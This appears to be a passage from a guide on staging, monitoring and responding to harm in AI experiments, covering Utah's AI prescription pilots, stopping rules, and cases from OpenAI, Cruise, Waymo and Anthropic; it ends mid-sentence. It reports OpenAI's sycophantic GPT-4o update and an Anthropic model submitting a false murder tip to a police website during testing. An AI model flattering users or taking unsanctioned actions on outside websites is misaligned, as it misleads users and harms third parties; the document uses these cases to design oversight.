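Checking every output before release protects people only if the reviewers pay attention. Someone who has approved 200 correct outputs in a row may only skim the next one. The developer can measure how many errors reviewers miss by planting a few and removing them before they reach anyone. Once reviewers check outputs only after release, how soon they check matters as much as how carefully. Weekly review is fast enough for a skin cream that causes a rash, but too slow for a drug that can cause internal bleeding within days.

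In *Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)*, Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose a three-stage framework that matches review to a project's maturity and its potential impact on people. They argue that traditional IRBs struggle because AI development is iterative and because its risks shift from individual research subjects to larger populations. Under such a framework, an early project that only analyzes old records could avoid a review designed for a live system. But a mature project can become an early-stage one again for safety purposes, as when a developer uses a new kind of reward to train a chatbot that millions of people have used for years. Considering the impact on people helps a board notice this.

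### Utah's first AI prescribing pilot

Utah has an unusually well documented example of a staged rollout. A 2024 law created the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily relax a state rule for one company if the agency that enforces the rule agrees, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. In October 2025 the office and the Division of Professional Licensing signed an agreement with Doctronic, which offers medical advice through a chatbot. The signed version is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*.

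The pilot opened to patients in January 2026 and covered 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). A patient proves their identity and photographs an old label or pill bottle. The system looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national database, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

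The agreement set out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah physician would review every renewal before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians would review every renewal afterward. From then on, they would review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The company would measure how often physicians agreed with the AI, among other things, but the agreement set no minimum score. It also set no deadline for the reviews in the second phase.

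The agreement didn't require a silent trial, although the system could have run unseen on some of the renewal requests doctors handle every day. At the launch, a state spokesperson told reporters that the AI's recommendations had matched those of doctors in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). That figure probably comes from a study cited in Doctronic's proposal and co-written by the company's chief executive. The study compared the AI with clinicians in 500 remote urgent-care visits. Their treatment plans agreed 99.2% of the time, but their leading diagnoses only 81%. Neither result helps much in judging whether someone should stay on a heart drug for another 90 days.

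The state later changed the first threshold. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, and the office must approve each advance. This improves on the original rule, under which nearly all of the first 250 patients could have been renewing allergy pills, and blood thinners would then have moved to the second phase along with everything else. However, the agreement's drug list puts aspirin in the same class as the much riskier blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. If the state uses those classes, enough aspirin renewals could move the other two drugs to the next phase.

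### The Medical Licensing Board's call for suspension

In an April 20 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) strongly recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that a refill is a clinical decision because someone has to check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without these checks, it said, patients can stay on outdated treatment for years.

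The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the two agencies replied that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and complained that it should have agreed on the letter in a public meeting. In May, Public Citizen (2026) backed the board's call for suspension.

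The state had the better argument on suspension itself, at least while physicians approved each prescription before it went out. But its reply did not explain why it had left out the board that licenses the state's doctors, and having physicians check every prescription would protect patients only until the second phase. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a report that a board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, was overseeing the program, and that Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated refills.

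In a May 6 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) responded to criticism of the system's limited access to patient information. The system could see which prescriptions a pharmacy had filled, but not the patient's full health record, including laboratory results and doctors' notes. The office conceded that missing information matters most in long-term treatment, which is what the pilot covers. It considered requiring either access to the record or a free video visit, but instead recommended encouraging patients to accept one of the two and recording why they declined. It noted that many ordinary refills also go through with little information, and that about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, so a strict requirement could exclude the people with the most to gain.

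The office justified this partly by claiming that the drug list excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposed that patients on some blood thinners have current laboratory values on file before a refill. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and the state has since done so. Several researchers described the problem in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, writing that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," as quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article in a newsletter on medical AI.

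The state has since given doctors a larger role. The licensing board now has a working group that comments on proposals, but it still can't veto them.

### What the pilot has found so far

After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as posing at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the office thought they posed little danger to typical users. The office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

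Data released in May showed that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor, according to TechTarget. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* noted that the sample was small and that the results came from Doctronic's own physicians, though the state had begun an independent review.

Nonalgorithmic reported, from data that journalists had obtained, that patients had made 2,317 requests by the end of September and the AI had completed fewer than 600 of them. Doctronic claimed 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians were reviewing the results for the state. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on safety concerns. If all 13 were among the renewals the AI completed, more than 2% of those raised such a concern. This suggests that the AI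 wasn't ready to work without someone checking first, although a safety concern isn't an injury and full checking exists to catch these cases.

### The October 2026 pilots and the draft law

The state then expanded the program with three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*. Nolla Health's pilot goes further than Doctronic's because its AI may issue a first prescription. It is limited to adults with milder acne and to treatments applied to the skin.

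ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes Nolla's stages. Two physicians independently approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, over at least four weeks. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients and lasts at least eight weeks, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a human. To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

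These terms are clearer than Doctronic's original ones. Under the state's rules for this kind of pilot, a company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the system returns to full human checking. Outside technical firms and academic health organizations examine the system's decisions and test its safeguards. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets auditors vetted by the office see data with names removed, and bars Nolla from using its terms of service to limit its liability for medical harm. The office has announced that outside evaluators will vet new proposals before it approves them.

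On November 24 the office posted a draft law for the 2027 legislative session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the draft distinguishes AI that only assists a clinician, AI that acts before a clinician reviews its output, and AI that works without meaningful review. Review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the particular output for the particular patient before it takes effect, and has the authority to reject it. Review doesn't count if it covers only a sample, happens afterward, or is done by a clinician with too many cases or too little time.

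By that definition, both Doctronic and Nolla lose meaningful review once they leave their first stage. The draft would allow those later stages only under a sandbox agreement, which could not waive malpractice liability. The office calls the draft "not set in stone."

### What 100, 250 or 500 clean cases can show

Suppose a system makes a serious error in a fraction p of cases. The chance that it gets through n independent cases without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

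(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation, called the rule of three, also gave the limit for the 10,000 simulated conversations. The table applies it to Utah's thresholds, including the 1,250 cases in Doctronic's first two phases combined.

| Cases with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors at that rate in 100,000 cases | Chance that a system with a 1% error rate gets this far without one |
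|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 | 37% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 8% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 | 0.7% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 | Almost none |

For acne creams, 100 cases may be enough to justify the next step, since most errors would cause irritation or wasted money, and physicians still review each case within a week. For blood thinners, a possible error rate of 1.2% is much too high to stop checking cases in advance. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without an error.

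The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every serious error and that later patients resemble the early ones. People who try an AI service in its first months may be younger or healthier than those who start later.

Doctors make mistakes with refills too, so the right test is whether the AI does worse than ordinary practice, not whether it is nearly perfect. That test requires measuring ordinary practice. Reviewers could judge a mixture of AI and human renewals without knowing which were which, but Utah's published stages don't require this.

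Agreement rates are even weaker evidence. If an AI agrees with physicians in 95 of 100 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. And if physicians would approve 95% of requests, a program that renewed everything would also score 95% while missing every patient who needed to stop the drug. For pilots like Nolla's, the state also requires that the AI never miss a "hard stop" such as a pregnancy, which helps because it covers the patients the AI should refuse. A board should ask how many such patients the test included. If there were only ten and the AI caught them all, it could still miss about a quarter of such patients in later use.

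In the sampling stage, only the cases someone checks count as evidence of how well the AI performs. Suppose an AI handles 5,000 prescription renewals a month and gets 5 of them dangerously wrong. A random 10% sample has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of missing all 5, and a 5% sample has a 77% chance. Reviewers would do better to check all renewals of the riskiest drugs and a small random share of the rest.

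### Stopping rules

A stage plan also needs stopping rules. The trigger can be a single event, such as a chatbot encouraging someone's plan for suicide, or a difference between groups that is too large to attribute to chance. The team should write both kinds of rule before it sees any results, because a team that has spent a year on a product will usually find a reason to dismiss a bad result.

Rules that respond to a difference between groups produce more false alarms when somebody checks the results repeatedly. The usual threshold of 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% only for a single comparison. In the invented eight-week companion chatbot test, a team that checked every week and stopped at the first "significant" difference would have about an 18% risk of a false alarm. The risk would be higher if each week's total didn't include the earlier weeks. Repeated checking can also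 make a feature look beneficial when it isn't. This is probably more common in companies, where a team can end an A/B test on the day its new feature happens to be ahead.

Sequential boundaries correct this by requiring stronger evidence at each look, so that the total risk across all looks stays at 5%. The statistician Stuart Pocock proposed one that is equally strict every time. With eight looks, its threshold is about 2.51 at each look instead of 1.96. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed one that is extremely strict at first and then loosens, with a threshold that falls from about 5.86 at the first of eight looks to about 2.07 at the last.

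The next table shows how many more mental health emergencies in the new version's group would stop the test at each of these thresholds. The figures are for a million people in each group, with about 25 emergencies a week expected on the old version.

| Time of look | Expected on the old version so far | Extra needed, no correction | Extra needed, Pocock | Extra needed, O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
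| Week 1 | 25 | 16 | 22 | 63 |
| Week 4 | 100 | 30 | 39 | 46 |
| Week 8 | 200 | 42 | 54 | 44 |

If the new version doubled the rate, it would cause about 25 extra emergencies in the first week. That would probably be enough to stop the test under Pocock's boundary, but under the O'Brien–Fleming boundary the test would run for another week or two, causing about 25 more emergencies each week. Drug trials often use the O'Brien–Fleming boundary because it prevents researchers from declaring success on thin early data. Pocock's seems better for harm, even though it is less sensitive at the end of the test. A board can use Pocock's boundary for harm and O'Brien–Fleming for benefit.

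No stopping boundary can make up for missing data. If news of an emergency takes three weeks to reach the company, the first weekly checks will miss most of the emergencies that have already happened.

### What a data monitoring board does

Someone outside the product team should review the results and apply the stopping rules. In large drug trials, a data monitoring board does this. The board usually includes doctors from the relevant field and a statistician, none of whom has a stake in the outcome. A statistician outside the trial team prepares results for each group. The board studies them in closed session and recommends that the trial continue, change, pause or stop. The people running the trial hear the recommendation but normally don't see how the groups compare, because early results might tempt them to treat the groups differently or change what they measure.

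Most companies show A/B test results to the product team on a live dashboard. A company could keep its dashboard for crashes and slow responses but send figures on users' safety only to the monitoring board.

The board also uses judgment in cases the rules don't anticipate. It might notice that the total number of emergencies looks normal but most emergencies on the new version involve people over 70. It can also decide not to stop the experiment when a threshold is crossed, for example because the excess comes from a single hospital that reported its cases twice. It should record its reasons, since someone may later have to judge that decision.

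These boards usually only make recommendations, and the sponsor decides what to do. For an AI experiment, the company could agree in advance to pause whenever the monitoring board advises it, and to tell the review body the same day. Utah has several parts of this arrangement: volunteer clinicians, monthly reports and outside auditors. But for the first months of Doctronic's pilot, the evidence on whether to move to the next stage came mainly from the company's own physicians.

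### How the GPT-4o update got through

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 also went through stages before its full release, but none of them was looking for the fault.

The A/B test measured much the same user approval that had helped train the model, so enrolling ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The expert testers gave the only useful warning, but they were mostly worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not told them to test for it.

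OpenAI released the model anyway and later called this the wrong decision. A stopping rule could have decided beforehand whether to release it. For instance, if two expert testers independently report that a model's behavior seems wrong, the release could wait until someone has worked out why. That would delay the release by a few days, and the investigation would sometimes find nothing.

OpenAI's rollout started on a Thursday and finished on Friday. Such a short stage can reveal crashes, but not whether flattery is making someone's bad decision worse. When OpenAI recognized the problem on Sunday, it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the effect that night. It began a rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Before approving a stage, a board should know how long reversing it would take, because people remain exposed until the reversal is complete.

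OpenAI afterward promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. These changes address what went wrong, and the most valuable is blocking a release on qualitative evidence. But the company still makes the decision itself, and no outside body can stop it. The volunteers may not help much with sycophancy, because they might enjoy flattery as much as other users.

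### When a changed model is a new experiment

A stage plan has to specify which changes to the model send the developer back to an earlier stage. A changed model should count as a new experiment if the change could plausibly alter any result that the review body relied on. For a language model, that includes:

- a new underlying model, even if an outside supplier made the switch
- training on a new kind of reward or on new user data
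- a new ability, such as remembering past conversations or sending the first message
- new kinds of users, or new drugs or decisions
- weaker safeguards, or fewer cases going to a human

Correcting a typing error or updating an emergency phone number doesn't require repeating a stage. The effect of other changes, such as rewording the standing instructions, is harder to predict, because they might do nothing or might change the model's whole manner. The developer can run both versions on a fixed set of difficult conversations and have someone outside the product team compare the replies without knowing which version produced them. If the reviewer can tell the versions apart, the developer repeats at least the last stage. Otherwise, the experiment continues.

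A developer can also get some changes approved in advance. The FDA lets makers of AI medical devices submit a plan that describes future modifications, how the maker will test them and what results the tests must show. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. This works best for narrow software with a measurable error rate. A board overseeing a companion chatbot could approve new crisis phone numbers this way, but not general improvements in warmth.

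A new experiment also restarts the count of error-free cases. If a developer updates its system after 200 of 250 cases, the new version will be tested on only 50. Even if it makes no errors in those, its true error rate could be as high as about 6% by the rule of three. Doctronic's agreement provides for regular updates and for feeding clinical outcomes back into training, but it has no clause that restarts the count, so its 250 reviewed cases could come from several versions. Utah's draft law would at least require hospitals to record which version of each AI tool is running.

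### A stage plan for the companion chatbot

The company in the invented case wants to start with a million people in each group. A review body could instead require this plan, with consenting adults only, and exclude teenagers until the adults' results are in.

| Stage | People on the new version | Checking | Shortest time | Needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsent replies | None | Clinicians grade replies to 10,000 stored messages | 2 weeks | No dangerous reply, and no more flattery than the old version |
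| 2. Supervised chats | 100 | A clinician approves each reply before the user sees it | 2 weeks | No dangerous reply, and clinicians catch at least 19 of 20 planted ones |
| 3. Next-day reading | 1,000 | Trained staff read every conversation within 24 hours | 4 weeks | No dangerous reply |
| 4. Small comparison | 20,000, with 20,000 on the old version | Staff read 5% of users' conversations and everything the software flags | 8 weeks | Distress, dependence and sleep no worse than on the old version, within margins set beforehand |
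| 5. Full comparison | Up to 960,000, with as many on the old version | As in stage 4, plus weekly looks by a data monitoring board | 8 weeks | The board's final report |

Stage 1 is the closest a companion chatbot can get to a silent trial. With the user's permission, the new version writes the next reply in a stored conversation, but nobody receives that reply. This tests only one reply at a time, because the user's next message was a response to the old version's reply.

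Stage 3 takes a lot of staff time. If one person's daily conversation takes five minutes to read, 1,000 people produce about 83 hours of reading a day, enough for about 11 full-time readers. The company could make the stage smaller, but it would learn less about how often dangerous replies occur. Even if none of the 1,000 people gets a dangerous reply, up to 0.3% of users could still get one, or about 2,900 of the 960,000 in the last stage. Stage 4 adds less evidence about dangerous replies than its size suggests, since staff read the conversations of only 1,000 randomly chosen people. Its main purpose is to measure distress and dependence, which are common enough to compare between groups. Emergencies would be too rare to compare, with only about four in each group.

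The early stages should include some lonely people and heavy users, who should get extra support. If the company tested the new version only on happy volunteers who chatted for five minutes a day, the people most likely to be hurt would first use it when it was already running at full scale.

The company could borrow its list of events that force a referral to a human from another Utah pilot, in which an AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. That pilot's agreement requires the AI to hand over any case with signs of self-harm, mania or worsening symptoms, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. A companion chatbot with nearly a million users would need enough staff to receive those cases, and the review body should see the staffing plan before stage 5.

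In the first three stages, a single dangerous reply would pause the experiment. That rule would stop almost any test in stage 5, because with hundreds of thousands of people taking part, even the old version will occasionally give a dangerous reply. In stage 5, staff would instead have 24 hours to send the same messages to both versions 100 times each. If the new version gave dangerous replies clearly more often, the company would move everyone back to the old one. Meanwhile, the data monitoring board would compare emergencies every week against Pocock's boundary, recalculated for the number of people who had joined.

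The company would also have to pause if it could no longer detect harm, for example if fewer than half of participants answered the weekly survey, or if people on the new version answered much less often than the others. In either case, a week without reported emergencies might only mean that the people in trouble had stopped replying.

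## Responding in the first days after serious harm

When serious harm occurs, nobody usually knows yet what caused it. A parent has written to customer support, or a bystander has filmed a crash. Finding the cause can take months, and people may remain exposed in the meantime, so the experimenter has to act before it understands what happened. It should:

1. Make people safe.
2. Pause the experiment, or the part that may be causing the harm.
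3. Preserve the logs and the exact version of the system.
4. Notify the review body and the authorities.
5. Tell participants.

Different people can protect users and preserve evidence at the same time. Protecting users should not wait for files to be copied, but someone has to start preserving evidence in the first hour, because pausing the system can destroy it. For example, OpenAI first responded to its sycophantic GPT-4o update by changing the model's standing instructions. A company that does this without saving the old instructions can no longer reproduce what its users saw.

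### What to preserve

A chatbot's reply depends on the model's weights, its standing instructions, the safety filters, the settings that control how random its wording is, and anything it has stored about the user. If any of these changes, the same message may get a different answer. The company should save all of these, along with the conversations, the record of which group each person was in, and any safety alerts, with a record of who saw them and when.

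The company should switch off automatic deletion and compute a "hash" of each saved file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the review body receives these codes on the first day, it can later check that the evidence is intact. A company that rents its model from a supplier should ask the supplier that day to keep the version the company was using.

Records can be useful long after they are made. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company used stored transcripts to discover in August an incident that had occurred in January.

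### What counts as serious

American research rules require reports of "unanticipated problems." OHRP's *Reviewing and Reporting Unanticipated Problems Involving Risks to Subjects or Others* (2007), guidance from the federal office that oversees IRBs, applies the term to an event that was unexpected, that the research may have caused, and that suggests the research is riskier than people had recognized. The harm can be social or economic as well as physical or psychological, and it can affect people outside the study.

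An adverse event is any medical or psychological setback during a study, whatever its cause. It is serious if it kills someone, threatens their life, puts them in the hospital or keeps them there longer, or causes lasting disability or a birth defect. An event that may need treatment to prevent one of these outcomes also counts as serious. OHRP notes that most adverse events are expected and don't need a report. In the invented companion chatbot experiment, a single mental health emergency would not by itself count as unexpected, but one that followed encouragement from the chatbot would.

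The FDA has a separate rule for investigational devices, which could include a chatbot tested as a treatment for depression. UCSF's *Amendments, Safety Reports & Annual Reports* defines an "unanticipated adverse device effect" as a death, life-threatening problem or other serious effect on health or safety that is caused by or associated with the device and whose nature, severity or frequency the application had not identified. The term also covers other unanticipated serious problems that affect participants' rights, safety or welfare.

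The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report such incidents, and Article 60 extends this duty to real-world tests. After an incident in a test, the provider must reduce the danger immediately, suspend the test until it has done so, or end the test. Under Article 73, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

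State laws on frontier AI are much narrower. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report "critical safety incidents." These include a death or injury caused by losing control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One suicide after ordinary conversations with a chatbot probably wouldn't qualify. New York's RAISE Act, also aimed at the largest developers, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

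### The deadlines

| Rules | Who must hear | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US research rules | The IRB | 1 week for an unanticipated problem that is a serious adverse event, 2 weeks for any other |
| US research rules | The institution's officials, the funding agency and OHRP | 1 month after the IRB receives the report |
| US device rules | The sponsor and the IRB, from the investigator | 10 working days |
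| US device rules | The FDA, IRBs and investigators, from the sponsor | 10 working days |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The market surveillance authority or the EU's AI Office | 2 days for a widespread infringement or critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days for other incidents |
| California's frontier AI law | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| California's frontier AI law, if death or serious injury is imminent | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
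| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The state | 72 hours |

The regulation requires only "prompt" reporting of research harms, and OHRP recommends the specific deadlines. eCFR's *§ 812.150 Reports* and FDA's *IDE Reports* give the deadlines for devices, and AI CERTs, a training company, lists the European ones. OHRP (2022) also asks institutions to report any suspension or termination of IRB approval, and a device sponsor has 5 working days to tell the FDA that an IRB has withdrawn its approval.

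An amending regulation changed the European dates in 2026, taking effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cobalt. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new start dates for the high-risk rules as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as hiring and education, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles 60 and 73 are in other chapters, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026. But both depend on a system being high-risk, so an authority probably could not enforce them before the later dates. A provider testing such a system now would still be wise to follow them.

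Under the amendment, the EU's AI Office now supervises systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model and will receive some serious incident reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A provider should find out before the test starts which office handles its system.

These deadlines are for reports, and an experimenter that waited for one before pausing could do a lot of damage. The device rules do require a sponsor that finds an unreasonable risk to end the investigation, "or parts of" it, within 5 working days of that finding and within 15 working days of first hearing about the problem. The wording is the same in the Code of Federal Regulations (1998) and the 2026 copy on FindLaw.

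Most of these deadlines also start only when someone becomes aware of the problem, so an experimenter that rarely looks for harm can meet every deadline and still report the harm months after it occurred.

### Pausing everyone or only one group

A pause should cover everyone who might be exposed to the same cause. Suppose an AI that renews prescriptions renews a blood thinner for a patient whose kidneys are failing. If the error occurred because the system has no access to laboratory results, the company could pause renewals only for drugs that depend on those results and keep renewing allergy pills. If the system opened the wrong patient's record, every renewal is suspect and the company should pause the whole service.

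A partial pause works only if the experimenter knows what distinguishes the dangerous cases and can keep the system away from them. If the experimenter doesn't know this, as is often true in the first hours, it should pause more than seems necessary and narrow the pause as it learns more.

Stopping can also hurt people. Someone whose insulin pump relies on an algorithm still needs insulin when the algorithm stops, and a patient whose heart drug is renewed by an AI still needs a prescription when the drug runs out. A driverless car that halts in a freeway lane endangers its passenger. Each system needs a safe way to stop, such as preset insulin doses, a doctor who takes over renewals, or a route to the nearest exit. The device rules address this danger in one situation, when a sponsor removes an investigator for breaking the rules. The sponsor must then have the device returned or disposed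 of, unless doing so would endanger a participant.

Suddenly shutting down a companion chatbot could be the worst option. When Replika's developer removed erotic role-play from its chatbot in February 2023, some users described grief, and the moderators of a Reddit forum for Replika users posted suicide prevention resources. A company that has to withdraw a new version should return people to the old one with their past conversations intact. If the old version may also be dangerous, the company could first restrict risky conversations and offer human support, then tell users when the service will end.

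### Cruise's incomplete account

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Engineers had designed this maneuver to make crash scenes safer, but the car's software didn't detect that a person was under the car.

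Cruise staff met with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The DMV said the staff didn't mention the dragging and showed a video that ended when the car first stopped. The agency learned of the dragging from another government body and received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had relied on the video instead of describing the dragging, and that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly.

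On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, citing the danger and the company's misrepresentation. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless service in every city. It had also omitted the dragging from its first written reports to the federal road safety agency. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay that agency $1.5 million, and in a separate criminal case it admitted submitting a false report and accepted a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December.

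A first report must include the worst thing the company already knows, even if it leaves the cause open. Cruise should have put the dragging in writing, near the top, and checked that officials could play the whole recording. Even if Cruise's staff meant to be open, the DMV went ten days without the full recording while the cars were still on the road. A review body can protect itself by asking whether anyone at the company knows of anything important missing from the report, and by recording the answer.

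### Waymo's partial pause

In November 2026 the DMV stopped only part of the service of Waymo, another driverless car company. Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, but on November 11 the DMV barred its cars from California's freeways, calling their repeated entry into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety," according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

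The California DMV's order barring Waymo robotaxis from freeways applies to both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo kept carrying passengers on city streets and voluntarily stopped using freeways in its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had been using freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

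Limiting the pause to freeways was reasonable because Waymo can route its cars around them, and a car at 65 miles an hour has nearly seven times the energy it has at 25. But city streets have construction zones too. A board considering a similar partial pause should ask whether the software recognizes closures better on city streets, or whether its mistakes there are only less likely to kill someone.

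Waymo had already voluntarily paused freeway driving in the spring, after incidents in Phoenix and the Bay Area, and recalled 3,871 vehicles, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. The DMV noted that the cars kept entering construction zones despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps that followed incidents on May 18. It said the new ban would last until Waymo showed that its corrections worked.

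The order didn't become public until November 17, and Waymo didn't extend the pause to other states until days after the DMV acted. Its cars in Arizona, Texas and Florida may have kept using freeways in the meantime. When the same system runs in several places, a regulator that stops it in one should tell the other regulators that day.

### Anthropic and people outside the test

An AI agent with internet access can affect people who have never heard of the experiment. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases in which the company's models took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In one, a model had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's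 *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, shut down the automated test responsible and added a check for future tests. It told the police on October 7. It then turned off internet access for all its internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior. The police called the delay in telling them "unacceptable."

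Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip, and the police were warned nine days later. A shorter reporting deadline would have helped only with those last nine days. A review body overseeing a test like this should therefore also limit how long detection can take, for example by requiring someone to check each day's actions on outside websites within 24 hours.

Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair, because the site's records marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to investigators. But the company couldn't have counted on the site's filtering to stop it. If detectives had received the tip, it could have led them to suspect an innocent person or given a grieving family false hope. An early warning would also have let the police find and keep their own record of the submission, which they located only after Anthropic contacted them.

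### The companion chatbot after a teenager's death

Suppose the invented company rejected the advice to leave teenagers out and ran the test as first planned, with teenagers in both groups. In the fifth week, the mother of a 16-year-old girl who was using the new version writes to customer support. Her daughter has died by suicide, and she has found conversations on the girl's phone in which the chatbot agreed that nobody would miss her.

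None of the rules in the table of deadlines clearly covers the company's test, so it may have no legal duty to report the death. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires a protocol for responding to suicidal messages and annual reports from July 2027, but sets no deadline for reporting an individual death. The review body should therefore have written its own timetable into the approval:

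| Time since the mother's message | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | Customer support alerts the safety officer on call, who can pause the test without asking the product team. A senior manager phones the mother. |
| 2 hours | Engineers save both versions and the girl's records, stop automatic deletion, and return the other teenagers on the new version to the old one. Nobody else joins the test. |
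| 6 hours | Trained staff look for similar conversations with other users and contact anyone who seems to be in danger. |
| 12 hours | The company gives the review body and the data monitoring board the facts it has, including the chatbot's worst replies. |
| 24 hours | Staff send the girl's messages to saved copies of both versions 100 times each. Unless the new version clearly does no worse, all 960,000 adults using it return to the old one. |
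| 48 hours | The company tells everyone in the test what has happened. |
| 3 days | It offers its records to the official investigating the death and informs regulators wherever the chatbot is available. |
| 7 days | It sends the review body a written report, listing what it still doesn't know. |
| 14 days | It sends an update, and the review body decides who will investigate the cause. |

The teenagers move back to the old version first because the known victim was one of them and switching them has few downsides. The case for moving the adults at once is almost as strong. If the new version doubled their rate of emergencies, waiting a day would mean about three more emergencies. But some participants in a test this large would die even if the new version were harmless, so a reasonable compromise is to give staff one day to compare the versions, then move the adults if the result is unclear.

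The manager who phones the mother should offer her a copy of the conversations if the law allows it, and shouldn't ask her to sign anything. The company's lawyers may prefer to say nothing, so the approval should require the company to give factual notices whether or not it accepts blame.

News of a suicide can distress people who are already at risk. The message to users should leave out the girl's identity and how she died, and include local crisis numbers. It could read:

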